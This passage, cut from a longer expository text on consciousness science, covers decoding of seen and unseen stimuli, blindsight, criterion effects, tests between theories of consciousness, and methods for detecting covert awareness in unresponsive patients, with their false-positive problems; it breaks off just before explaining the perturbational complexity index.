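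However, the volunteers could see the display alternating and missed only the angle of the lines, as Boynton (2005) pointed out in *Imaging orientation selectivity*. The experiment is therefore about the content of experience and not its presence, since nobody doubts that the volunteers were conscious throughout. It illustrates the distinction between a piece of information and the fact that it is conscious, which White, in *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness*, says people often fail to draw. The decoder found the information, but the only evidence about whether it was conscious came from the volunteers' guesses.

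The drop from 80 to 57 percent does not by itself show that the lines were invisible. The visible and hidden lines also differed physically, as Haynes and Rees noted, and anything that weakens the signal will make a decoder less accurate. A researcher who knew only that a decoder was right 57 percent of the time could not tell whether the volunteer had missed the lines or had seen them clearly while the scanner worked badly.

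Later work makes it less clear where in the brain the information about unseen stimuli is. Haynes and Rees could reliably decode the tilt of masked stimuli only from V1, and not from the next two visual areas. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* reports almost the reverse, with unseen stimuli decoded only from higher visual cortex on the left side, the tip of the temporal lobe and part of the frontal lobe. Even for stimuli that people saw, accuracy was only about 55 percent, probably because the scanner mixed the response to the stimulus with the response to the mask. *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex* also warns that strong responses to bright or moving masks may obscure the response to the target. A failure to decode something from one area is therefore weak evidence that the area does not process it.

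### One display, two experiences

In binocular rivalry, which Logothetis studied in monkeys, each eye is shown a different picture, and the experience alternates between the two while the screen stays the same. A decoder that tracked only what was on the screen would give the same output throughout.

Decoders follow the alternation instead. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* (Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard, 2014) reviews studies that predicted which picture a volunteer was experiencing. Haynes and Rees used fMRI from V1 and the two neighbouring areas, while Sandberg's group used recordings of the brain's magnetic field. With the magnetic recordings, accuracy peaked at around 75 percent overall, but exceeded 85 percent for three of eight volunteers and reached about 95 percent for one. Ten sensors at the back of the head did nearly as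 well as the best set. As with the sites in the toy decoder, none of the ten was useful alone.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that decoding can help separate a correlate of experience from the processes that come before or after it. If a brain process is the experience, it should occur on every trial when a person has the experience and on no others, so it should predict her reports consistently. A process that only helps bring about the experience will sometimes occur without it, and a consequence of the experience, such as storing it in memory, will sometimes not occur. In their rivalry recordings, activity between about 130 and 320 milliseconds after the pictures appeared predicted reports consistently, while an earlier and a later response did not. They acknowledge that the method cannot separate a correlate from a by-product that occurs every time.

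Binocular rivalry is better evidence than masking that a decoder can track what someone experiences, because the images on the screen stay the same while the experience changes. But volunteers had to indicate which picture they saw, and researchers trained the decoder to predict those answers. It may therefore have picked up activity from noticing a switch, deciding what to say or moving a finger.

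### Taking away the report

Researchers have tried to remove this problem with no-report experiments, which infer what people are experiencing without asking them to signal it. In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues compared rivalry with and without active reporting, as described in *A new no-report paradigm*. Many of the changes in higher brain regions such as the frontal lobe disappeared when volunteers did not report the switches. According to Cohen et al. (2024), other proposed signatures of consciousness have also disappeared without reporting, including the P3b, a late EEG wave that many researchers had linked to awareness.

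In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) used an eye reflex to infer what two monkeys saw, having never trained them to report it. When a monkey or a person watches a drifting pattern, the eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, so the direction of the slow movement reveals the direction of the pattern. The researchers showed one eye a pattern drifting upwards and the other a pattern drifting downwards. Whenever the slow movement changed direction, they inferred that the monkey's experience had changed too.

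Meanwhile, electrodes recorded from the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which handles planning and decisions. The researchers identified 987 units, each a single neuron or a small group that the electrode could not separate. In one analysis of 364 units that preferred one direction of drift, 76 percent were more active on average when the monkey's eyes indicated that it was experiencing that direction.

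As a control for the decoding test, the researchers also ran trials without rivalry, in which the pattern on the screen really did change direction. They trained a decoder on one type of trial and tested it on the other. Accuracy reached 95 percent, so the prefrontal activity during rivalry closely resembled the activity when the monkey simply saw the pattern its eyes were following.

A decoder might have succeeded by detecting the eye movements themselves. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues had the monkeys stare at a fixed spot, which suppressed the reflex, while a single pattern drifted past. Decoders trained on trials with the reflex could identify the direction in trials without it, and vice versa. But they did not use this control during rivalry, when they needed the reflex to know what the monkey was experiencing.

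These findings seem to conflict with Frässle's finding that much of the frontal activity vanished without report. Hatamimajoumerd, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile the results in *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*. They scanned volunteers who saw some pictures and missed others because of a mask. When volunteers reported what they saw, visible pictures strongly raised the overall activity of the frontal lobe. Without reports, this increase disappeared, but the researchers could still decode from the pattern of frontal activity whether a picture had been visible. As in the toy decoder, activity can rise at one site and fall at another, which changes the pattern but leaves the average the same.

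In no-report experiments, researchers analyse trials on which subjects don't report their experience, but interpreting those trials still depends on reports collected elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues could treat the eye reflex as a sign of experience because earlier studies had found that its direction matches what observers report during rivalry. Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues could label a picture "visible" without asking because people do report seeing pictures shown in that way. Kronemer, Prince and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, used eye measurements to classify pictures as seen or unseen when volunteers gave no report, but a classifier of this type has to be trained on trials with reports. Anyone who doubts the reports therefore has equal reason to doubt the eye measures that depend on them.

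Another weakness of the reflex is that if the eyes follow whichever motion signal is dominant in the brain, they would change direction in the same way whether or not the monkey experienced the motion. Most people would dismiss the possibility that a healthy, awake monkey doesn't experience it, and they are probably right, but their reason is that the monkey resembles people who can speak, not the results of the experiment.

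A monkey that does not press a bar may still notice that the pattern has changed and attend to it. So no-report methods can show that frontal activity is not just preparation for a report, but not that it is free of thought about the experience. Their results can also complicate the search for experience in brain areas that encode only what a person sees. *A new no-report paradigm* describes neurons specialised for faces that encoded both the picture the monkey was experiencing and the one it was not.

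### Blindsight and cautious answers

The volunteers in Haynes and Rees's experiment could not use the information that V1 carried, but people with blindsight can use some of what they say they do not see. The best-known early case is D.B., a patient whom Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of his right visual cortex, and he said he could see nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. But when Weiskrantz's group persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. His guesses showed, without a decoder, that his brain had processed the letters.

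D.B.'s case is evidence of content without experience only if he was right that he saw nothing. Phillips thinks blindsight patients have poor but conscious vision, so he can accept all of the guessing results and still dispute the patients' claims that they saw nothing. A patient used to normal sight might have a faint, odd impression on the blind side and not count it as seeing. This raises the question of how strong an experience has to be before a person will call it "seen", which also arises in laboratory experiments with healthy people.

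Suppose a researcher shows a volunteer the same faint picture many times. The strength of the signal it produces in her brain varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. On blank trials the signal averages 0. The volunteer says "seen" whenever the signal is above some threshold c, and "unseen" otherwise. The average signal on the picture trials that she calls "unseen" is then

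1.5 − φ(c − 1.5)/Φ(c − 1.5),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the proportion of the curve below that point. For a threshold of 0.5, this is 1.5 − 0.242/0.159, or about 0. For a threshold of 2, it is 1.5 − 0.352/0.691, or about 1.

| Threshold | Picture trials called "unseen" | Average signal, "unseen" | Average signal, "seen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ready to say "seen") | 16% | 0.0 | 1.8 |
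| 2.0 (cautious) | 69% | 1.0 | 2.6 |

If the volunteer readily says "seen", her brain's average response to unseen pictures is the same as its response to a blank screen, and the researcher will conclude that unseen pictures leave little trace. If she is cautious, a decoder can easily tell unseen pictures from blanks, and the researcher will conclude that the brain processes pictures unconsciously. The pictures and the brain's responses are identical in both cases, and only her label for the borderline trials has changed. Caution also raises the average for "seen" trials, so it makes conscious processing look stronger too. The difference between the two averages, which researchers use to look for correlates of consciousness, changes much less, from about 1.8 to 1.65.

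Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, tested whether this happens in practice. Volunteers watched a rapid stream of textures and pressed a button if one of them contained a square. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money if they missed a square. In others, they received the same penalty for reporting a square that was not there. The penalties moved the volunteers' threshold for reporting a square by about one standard deviation but only slightly affected how well they could detect it. Their d′ was 2.12 when they were ready to say "yes" and 2.39 when they were cautious.

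In a second experiment, volunteers used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from 0 for no experience to 3 for a clear experience. Researchers designed it so that people would choose 0 only when they had seen nothing. Fahrenfort and colleagues also told volunteers to keep answering based on what they experienced, whatever the feedback. The penalties moved the threshold even more than in the first experiment.

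A decoder trained to detect the square from EEG did better when volunteers were cautious, as the simulation had predicted, but not on every type of trial. *Did you see it?* (Liu, 2025) reports that caution improved decoding of "unseen" trials in the first experiment and of "seen" trials in the second. Further simulations suggested that caution mainly inflates decoding of "unseen" trials when people detect the stimulus easily, and of "seen" trials when they find it hard to detect.

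Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, replied that earlier experiments had already shown the main effects, and that researchers had known the limits of subjective measures for decades without giving up on them. This is a fair defence of asking people what they see, but a weaker defence of studies that used "unseen" trials to show that the brain can do something unconsciously, because an unknown number of those trials may have involved a weak experience.

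Fahrenfort and colleagues also assume that the penalties changed what volunteers said but not what they experienced. They cite a survey at a conference of consciousness researchers, in which roughly two thirds thought that threshold shifts caused by rewards involve no change in conscious perception. The assumption is sensible, but the EEG did not test it. The model also does not specify where on the scale of signal strength experience begins, so a trial with a signal of 1 that a cautious volunteer calls "unseen" might have involved a faint experience or none.

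The threshold problem is much more serious for blindsight than for Haynes and Rees's result. Their volunteers had to choose between two tilts and did no better than chance, but a blindsight patient guesses well, and the only sign that he lacks experience is that he says so. People with blindsight may be cautious, as Phillips suspects. But caution alone does not explain why someone who is right nine times out of ten on a forced choice would keep insisting that he sees nothing, unless his experience is also very different from ordinary seeing.

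### Matching the content of experience

Researchers who look for the neural correlate of a particular experience often look for brain activity with the same content. If a person experiences red, the correlate should be activity that represents red. Logothetis's rivalry experiments are the classic example. According to *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* (Kozuch and Kok, 2026), about 80 percent of neurons in V1 kept representing both eyes' pictures, while about 90 percent of those in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to whole objects, alternated along with the experience. This counts against V1 as the correlate and leaves the inferior temporal cortex as a candidate.

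In 2004 the philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson objected that such comparisons never find a true match. A neuron in the visual cortex might respond to a vertical edge in one small patch of the visual field. A person looking at the same edge experiences it as the side of a door, standing out from the wall behind it and seen from her position. They argued that no neuron's response has this kind of content, and neither does the response of a group of neurons described in the same way. Activity in a brain area can rise and fall with an experience, as it does in the inferior temporal cortex, without having the same content.

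Kozuch and Kok do not try to match the whole experience. They limit the comparison to what they call base experience, the arrangement of hues and brightnesses across the visual field. Someone looking at a banana on a white plate has yellow in one region and white in the surrounding one. A researcher can write this down as a list, giving each region's position and size in degrees, followed by its hue and brightness. She can make the same kind of list for a group of neurons by finding which colours make them respond and where in the visual field those colours have to be. Kozuch and Kok propose comparing the two lists in three respects:

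- **Region.** Neurons that represent colour only at the centre of gaze cannot be the whole basis of an experience that is coloured out to the edges.
- **Grain.** If a person experiences colour in patches as small as 0.1 square degrees, neurons that only register patches of 0.5 square degrees are too coarse.
- **Colour.** The neurons have to represent the colour that the person experiences, which may differ from the colour that is there.

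Illusions make comparing colours especially useful. In one that Kozuch and Kok discuss, colour seems to spread over a surface that does not have it. Researchers detected large illusory surfaces like this in higher visual areas but not in V1 or the area next to it, which is evidence that neither area is the basis of the experience.

This is a reasonable but partial answer to Noë and Thompson. Experiences and neurons can both be about a yellow patch in a certain place, even if only the experience is about a banana. But the method leaves out most of what Noë and Thompson thought was missing, such as the way an object stands out from its background. It also relies on reports to fill in one of the two lists. Kozuch and Kok think this does little harm, because people's judgements about plainly visible colours are among the most reliable that psychologists use. They also suggest checking the results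 with no-report experiments.

They offer matching as a necessary but not sufficient condition for being the basis of an experience, so a mismatch can rule out a candidate. They set aside the question of what makes any content conscious at all. The image file in a digital camera could match someone's experience of a beach in region, grain and colour, but nobody concludes that the camera is experiencing the beach.

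Even a mismatch between decoded content and reported experience can be hard to establish in the prefrontal cortex. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex mostly respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, and decoders exploit this orderly map. The prefrontal cortex has no map as clear, so if a researcher cannot decode fine colour patterns there, the region may not represent them, or her scanner and decoder may be unable to detect them.

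### What a contest between theories could decode

The same uncertainty affected the largest direct test of theories of consciousness so far. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, brought together supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither, who agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count against it. According to global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex broadcasts the content of experience to the rest of the brain, so a decoder should find that content there. Supporters of integrated information theory place the basis of experience mostly at the back of the brain and expect decoding to work best there.

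The researchers recorded from 256 people, 120 of them with fMRI, 102 with magnetic recordings and 34 through electrodes that doctors had implanted to treat epilepsy. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. Faces and objects were relevant to the task in some blocks and irrelevant in others. To make sure the decoders were not picking up the task, the researchers trained them on one type of block and tested them on the other.

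| What researchers decoded | Chance | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, from electrodes | 50% | over 95% | 70%, briefly |
| Face or object, from fMRI | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Which way a face was turned, from electrodes | 33% | 95% | not above chance |
| Which way a face was turned, from magnetic recordings | 33% | 75% | 35% |

Both theories passed the test with faces and objects. The direction of the face was a harder test for global workspace theory, because participants could plainly see which way each face was turned. Researchers found almost no sign of face direction in the prefrontal cortex, and the 35 percent result from the magnetic recordings may have come from areas further back. They also could not tell from prefrontal activity which particular face or object a person was looking at. They suggested that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast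 only part of what people experience, such as general categories.

Decoding from both regions together was no better than decoding from the back of the brain alone, as supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. They had declared this prediction non-critical beforehand, so a failure would not have counted heavily against the theory. They did so because the theory is about information from the system's own point of view, which depends on how its parts affect one another. A decoder measures how much an outside observer can learn from the system, which can be very different. For example, a detective can work out who held a glass from a fingerprint on it, even though the fingerprint is not information for the glass itself.

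This reason protects the theory from an unfavourable result, but nearly everyone in the dispute has to accept some version of it, since Haynes and Rees's decoder extracted information that was of no use to the people whose brains it came from. It also weakens its supporters' case for locating experience at the back of the brain, because if decodable information is the wrong sort of information, successful decoding from there is only weak support. The theory did worse on a prediction about connections within the brain, which its supporters did consider critical. They expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person experienced a picture, but the researchers found no such lasting synchrony. Global workspace theory also failed a critical prediction, that the prefrontal cortex would respond again when a picture disappeared.

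Ferrante and colleagues discuss the objection that their decoders tracked the processing of pictures and not consciousness. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment contained no case in which the brain processed a picture without the person experiencing it. They reply that they were looking for errors in the theories, not for the correlates of consciousness. Easily visible pictures help with that, because nobody can blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. If, according to a theory, a region must carry whatever a person experiences, and the region lacks something she experiences, that is evidence against the theory. But finding something in a region does not show that she experiences it, since V1 can carry information about a tilt that she does not experience.

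Two members of the team, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, have since questioned another assumption. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), they argue that waking life is not a continuous stream of conscious representations, and that the belief that it is has led the field into its present impasse. The trial had assumed that someone looking at a face for a second and a half experiences it for a second and a half. If experience is patchier, researchers would no longer know exactly when to expect the brain activity they were looking for, and asking participants would help only if people can tell when their experience has gaps.

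### Is it experience or processing?

In May 2026 Hakwan Lau, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang and Joseph LeDoux turned these worries into a general criticism of the field in their *Neuron* paper, *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, most claims that animals, fetuses, brain organoids or AI systems may be conscious rest on markers that track a general capacity for processing information, not subjective experience itself.

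AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* applies the argument to three of the most common methods: masking, binocular rivalry and stimuli at the threshold of visibility. Lau and his co-authors, like Michel, object that manipulations that stop people from seeing a picture often stop their brains from processing it properly too. The difference between the "seen" and "unseen" conditions then includes everything the brain does with a well-processed picture, such as working out what category of thing it shows. A researcher who takes that difference as the marker of consciousness may have found a marker of thorough processing instead.

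Haynes and Rees's results fit this description. Masking the lines made the tilt harder to decode from V1 as well as harder to see. A researcher comparing the two conditions would find many differences, most of which might have nothing to do with experience. In Kapoor and colleagues' rivalry experiment, prefrontal activity likewise carried very little information about the pattern the monkey was not experiencing. The face neurons that encoded both pictures suggest the problem is less severe in some parts of the brain than in others.

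The criticism matters when researchers want to use such a marker on a being that cannot report its experience. If the marker tracks thorough processing, an AI system that analyses pictures well may have something like it whether or not the system experiences anything. Lau and his co-authors argue that researchers should first check whether their methods measure experience. They do not argue that AI systems, animals or organoids lack it.

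They think it is better to study blindsight and hemispatial neglect, in which people with brain damage fail to notice one side of their surroundings although they still have some basic perception of it. In these patients, experience seems to disappear while much of the processing survives, so comparing such cases should come closer to isolating what experience adds.

Most replies so far address the remedy rather than the diagnosis. Schwitzgebel's comparison with height and bone length applies here too, since holding processing fixed may remove some of what researchers are looking for. So does the threshold problem, because anyone who shares Phillips's doubts about the patients' denials will not accept that the experience is missing.

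Cohen and Dennett could accept blindsight as a good test case but reject the description of D.B. as having ordinary processing without experience. On their view, he lacked the type of processing that would have let him attend to the letters, describe them and act on them without being told to guess. A marker found by comparing his blind side with his sighted side would then be a marker of global availability, and there would be no further experience for it to miss. Lau and his co-authors would look for the same marker in the same patients, and both groups would have to ask the patients which side they could see.

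## Finding awareness in patients who cannot respond

Doctors have to judge whether a vegetative patient is aware without the verbal reports that blindsight patients can give of what they see. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* treats this as a harder case of the problem of other minds, because the other person cannot communicate. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* puts the number of vegetative patients in the UK at between 4,000 and 16,000. Up to three times as many are in a minimally conscious state, with slight or fluctuating signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

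### An instruction instead of a stimulus

After scanning Kate Bainbridge, Adrian Owen tried to find out whether other patients understood speech. Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?* describes how he played them sentences containing ambiguous words, such as "The dates and pears are in the bowl". Healthy people have to work harder to understand such sentences, and the extra effort is visible in their fMRI scans. A 30-year-old man incapacitated by a stroke showed the same pattern. But whenever Owen told a neurologist or an anaesthetist that a patient was perceiving speech, they asked, "but is he conscious?" The question was fair because the speech areas of his sedated volunteers had also responded normally.

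In 2006 Owen and his colleagues used fMRI to scan a 23-year-old woman who had been vegetative since a road accident. They told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest, and repeated this several times. They did the same with imagining walking through the rooms of her home. Their paper, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, reported that imagining tennis activated her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. Imagining the walk activated the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places, and parts of the parietal and premotor cortex. Her activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of twelve healthy volunteers who did the same tasks.

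*Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* gives the usual reason for treating such a result as evidence of awareness. If a task requires conscious processing, and a patient's brain response is sustained and resembles that of healthy people doing the task, then she is probably conscious. Applied to this patient, the argument runs like this:

1. To do as she was told, she had to hear the words, understand them, remember them, keep imagining for half a minute and stop when told to rest.
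2. As far as anyone knows, people do all this only when they are aware of the instruction.
3. Her brain activity shows that she did it.
4. So she was probably aware.

Doctors reason the same way when a patient squeezes their hand on request. The scan replaces the squeeze in step 3, and step 2 is the bridging principle in both cases.

### Could the words have done it?

The neurologists Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. People process some words without being aware of them, and hearing "tennis" might activate the movement areas of a brain that had often linked the word with swinging an arm.

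Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, answered that automatic responses to words last a few seconds, whereas the patient's lasted the full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest. Automatic responses also occur in areas that process words, while hers were in areas that people use to imagine movements and places. Greenberg had proposed testing this by playing sentences that mention tennis without asking for anything. The team played a healthy volunteer sentences such as "The man played tennis" and found no significant sustained activity anywhere in the brain.

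This control is good evidence against the idea that single words caused the activity, though it tested only one volunteer. It is weaker evidence against the broader possibility that a damaged brain might carry out an instruction without the patient being aware of it, because the volunteer was awake and aware and heard no instruction. Owen's team called the patient's responses "impossible to explain in terms of automatic brain processes", a stronger claim than this control can support.

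Nachev and Husain had also demanded proof that the brain activity cannot occur without awareness. Owen's team correctly replied that this would take an infinite number of experiments. But doctors only need to know roughly how often the activity occurs without awareness, and later researchers have had to address that question.

The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, also questioned why the patient never moved on purpose if she was conscious, since her motor pathways were undamaged. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Owen and a colleague reported a possible reason from another patient who responded only in the scanner. This patient had damage to the fibres between the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the part of the cortex that sends out movement commands, but the fibres to his supplementary motor area were intact. He might therefore have been able to plan a movement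 but not start it.

### A code for yes and no

Martin Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients, some vegetative and some minimally conscious. Five produced the expected brain activity for at least one task. When doctors re-examined these five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

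The team then asked one of the five patients yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He was to imagine tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. For five of six questions, his brain activity clearly matched one of the two tasks, and all five answers were correct. For the sixth, there was almost no activity in the relevant areas. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 percent of the time.

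Monti's procedure also deals with the objection about trigger words better than Owen's control did. After each question, the researchers cued the reply with the word "answer", whether the correct reply was yes or no. Because the cue was always the same, it could not have set off tennis activity on one occasion and walking activity on another. The difference had to come from what the patient knew about his family and how he applied the code.

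Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*, took the method further with a patient who had already shown that he could follow imagery instructions, although his doctors had never been able to communicate with him at the bedside. They gave him reasoning problems in the scanner and concluded that he was working out logical answers.

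The scanner detected blood flow in a few regions of the brain, although people often describe these results as scans that detect consciousness. The evidence for awareness is that the blood flow changed as patients followed an instruction or answered a question. A person with locked-in syndrome who blinks once for yes is also answering a question, and nobody thinks the doctor who counts the blinks is observing the patient's experience. Monti's scanner was likewise a channel for report. It let researchers use the method they use with healthy volunteers on a man who had no other way to answer.

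The method also has the same limits as report. The scan shows that the patient chose "tennis", but it would show the same thing whether he imagined tennis vividly or so faintly that he would hardly call it an image. Cohen and Dennett could take Monti's result as nearly settling the matter, but someone who separates experience from access will still need step 2 of the argument.

Kate's scan in 1997 gave her no channel for report, because the researchers asked her to do nothing.

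### One patient in four

For years the evidence came mostly from small studies at single hospitals. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. The patients' median age was 38, and half had injuries from accidents or other blows to the head. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside without knowing the results of the brain tests. Within a week of that examination, the patients also had an fMRI or EEG test, or both, in which they heard instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand".

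Of 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) followed them in the scanner or on EEG. *Can she hear me?* (2026) says that up to one in four patients diagnosed as vegetative may do so, but this is a little high for the patients in this study. The 241 included 101 minimally conscious patients, who already showed some sign of awareness, and 32 of them followed commands in the scanner or on EEG. Of the 140 whom the examiners classed as vegetative or comatose, 28 (20 percent) did so.

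Among patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 36 percent of those with traumatic injuries passed a brain test, compared with 9 percent of those whose brains had lost oxygen, mostly through cardiac arrest. Of the patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 46 percent passed at least one, compared with 18 percent of those who had only fMRI and 13 percent of those who had only EEG. The pass rate at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 percent, probably because the centres used different tasks and analyses and recruited different patients. Bodien and colleagues warn that their patients were not a representative sample, since those with long-standing injuries had survived and had access to a research hospital.

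The other 112 patients did follow commands at the bedside, but the brain tests detected this ability in only 43 of them (38 percent). The tests require more than the bedside examination, since a patient must keep up a mental task for minutes rather than move once. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* adds that patients must understand language to follow the instructions, and brain damage may have destroyed that ability. Even healthy people sometimes fail, with pass rates of 70 to 100 percent in the small groups that the six centres tested.

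fMRI and EEG hardly agreed with each other. The measure of agreement that Bodien and colleagues used is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it came out at 0.02 to 0.04. They suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates from day to day or that the two methods measure different things. Low agreement is also what one would expect if a good many of the positive results were false.

Later work has raised the estimate. Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, in *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, pooled 94 studies of 2,652 patients and found signs of covert consciousness in 33 percent. Some of these studies used passive tests, in which patients only had to listen, but the figure was still 32 percent when the analysis included only tests with a task. Studies with stricter rules for a positive result found fewer such patients, and studies that gave each patient more EEG sessions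 found more. Strict rules will miss some patients who really are following instructions, and repeated sessions will catch patients on a good day, but false positives would produce the same pattern.

### What a positive result is worth

A doctor who receives such a result wants to know how likely her patient is to be aware. Suppose she put the chance at 20 percent before the test, and the test detects 25 percent of aware patients and wrongly flags 5 percent of unaware ones. Out of 1,000 patients like hers, 200 are aware, and the test flags 50 of them and misses 150. The other 800 are unaware, and the test flags 40 of them and does not flag 760.

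- If the result is positive, her patient is one of 90 whom the test flags, and 50 of those are aware. The chance rises to 50/90, or about 56 percent.
- If it is negative, her patient is one of 910, and 150 of those are aware. The chance falls only to 150/910, or about 16 percent.

She therefore learns almost nothing from a negative result, because the test misses most aware patients. A positive result raises her estimate that her patient is aware by a lot, but still leaves nearly an even chance that he is not. The final figure also depends on her estimate before the test. If his brain had gone without oxygen after a cardiac arrest, she might start with a 5 percent chance that he is aware, and the same positive result would raise it only to 21 percent.

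Researchers can estimate the 25 percent in this example by giving the test to patients who are plainly aware, as Bodien and colleagues did, and counting how many pass. The 5 percent is much harder to estimate because doing so requires identifying unconscious cases, which is the problem Browning and Veit raise.

### Where could the 5 percent come from?

A test can wrongly identify an unaware patient as aware, either because random fluctuations in the recording look like a response or because the patient's brain responds to the command without the patient being aware of it.

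Researchers can measure the effect of random fluctuations without knowing who is aware, because they only need recordings of people who heard no command. *Covert Consciousness* (2025) calls for systematic validation of the methods. One proposal was a "ghost response check", which means running the analysis on recordings made when nobody gave a task. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and applied them to ordinary hospital recordings from 974 patients as if commands had come at set times, so every positive result was false.

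Seven of the ten analyses flagged between 0 and 7 percent of patients, but the other three flagged 14, 22 and 23 percent. The rates were similar in 730 new patients. The same three also flagged between 12 and 27 percent of people in a coma 24 hours after cardiac arrest. One of them flagged 29 of 83 patients whose EEG showed a suppressed background, meaning almost no electrical activity. Repeating a test made the problem worse. One analysis of a test in which patients attend to vibrations on the skin flagged 14 percent of patients after one run and 63 percent after seven.

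The effect on the doctor's estimate is large. If she starts at 20 percent and the test still detects 25 percent of aware patients, her conclusion depends on the rate of false alarms like this:

| Unaware patients flagged | Chance of awareness after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 16% |
| 5% | 56% | 16% |
| 14% | 31% | 18% |
| 23% | 21% | 20% |

With the last rate, the test result hardly changes her mind. This understates the value of the real analyses, since those three were also good at detecting genuine responses in volunteers and stroke patients. The rebuilt versions may also differ from the originals. When the team wrote a second version of two analyses from the published descriptions, its results often differed from those of the first.

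Gorenshtein and colleagues also showed that some of these errors can be fixed. The analysis that flagged 23 percent compared brain rhythms during a command with those during rest, and treated several measurements from one command as if they were independent. Correcting this mistake cut false alarms to 0.8 percent in new patients. The corrected analysis still detected the difference between imagery and rest in 93 percent of sessions with stroke patients who were doing the task.

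But they say clearly that these are not false-positive rates for patients who hear commands and don't follow them. A recording without commands cannot show how often an unaware brain responds to one, the possibility Nachev and Husain raised. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a 2026 review of scanning with light through the skull, says that a positive result depends on the patient's active participation, which is absent without awareness. Testing that assumption would require people who hear the commands and are known to be unaware, and each candidate group has a problem.

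Researchers could measure a test's false-positive rate on anaesthetised volunteers, but they call these volunteers unaware because they don't respond and remember nothing afterwards. Some surgical patients under general anaesthesia squeeze a hand on request, if a cuff has kept the muscle relaxant out of that arm, and later don't remember doing it. If 5 percent of anaesthetised volunteers followed commands in a scanner, that could mean that the test had a 5 percent false-positive rate or that those volunteers had been aware. Patients who never recover cannot say whether they were aware, and those who do recover may have forgotten, as Kate forgot her scan. Dead people are certainly unaware, but their brains are inactive, so they cannot show what a living but unaware brain does.

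The missing false-alarm rate also affects the estimate of how many patients are aware. In Bodien's study, 25 percent of the 241 patients who did not respond at the bedside passed a brain test. Suppose that those who could follow commands passed at the same rate as responsive patients, 38 percent. If nobody passed falsely, about 65 percent of the 241 could follow commands. The estimate falls to about 60 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about 42 percent with a rate of 15 percent, and zero with a rate of 25 percent. The calculation is rough, since unresponsive patients may well find the tests harder than responsive patients do.

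Recovery gives some independent evidence. Patients who pass the tests tend to recover faster and further, and in the eight studies with follow-up that Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young pooled, they improved much more than patients who did not pass. So the tests probably detect something real about the brain. But a less damaged brain would also be more likely to recover, whether or not the patient was aware on the day of the test.

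In practice, doctors rely on step 2 of the argument and treat the rate of automatic responses as low. This is reasonable because nobody has described a process that would make an unaware brain keep up tennis imagery for 30 seconds and stop on request, let alone answer questions about a man's father. The reasoning is stronger for more demanding tasks, so the five correct answers in Monti's study are much better evidence than one positive EEG.

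### A pulse instead of a question

Every command test fails patients who are deaf, who no longer understand speech or who are too drowsy to keep going. The perturbational complexity index avoids this by asking nothing of the patient. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013. The idea, which came partly from integrated information theory, is that a conscious brain responds to a disturbance in a way that is both widespread and varied. Researchers calculate the index as follows:

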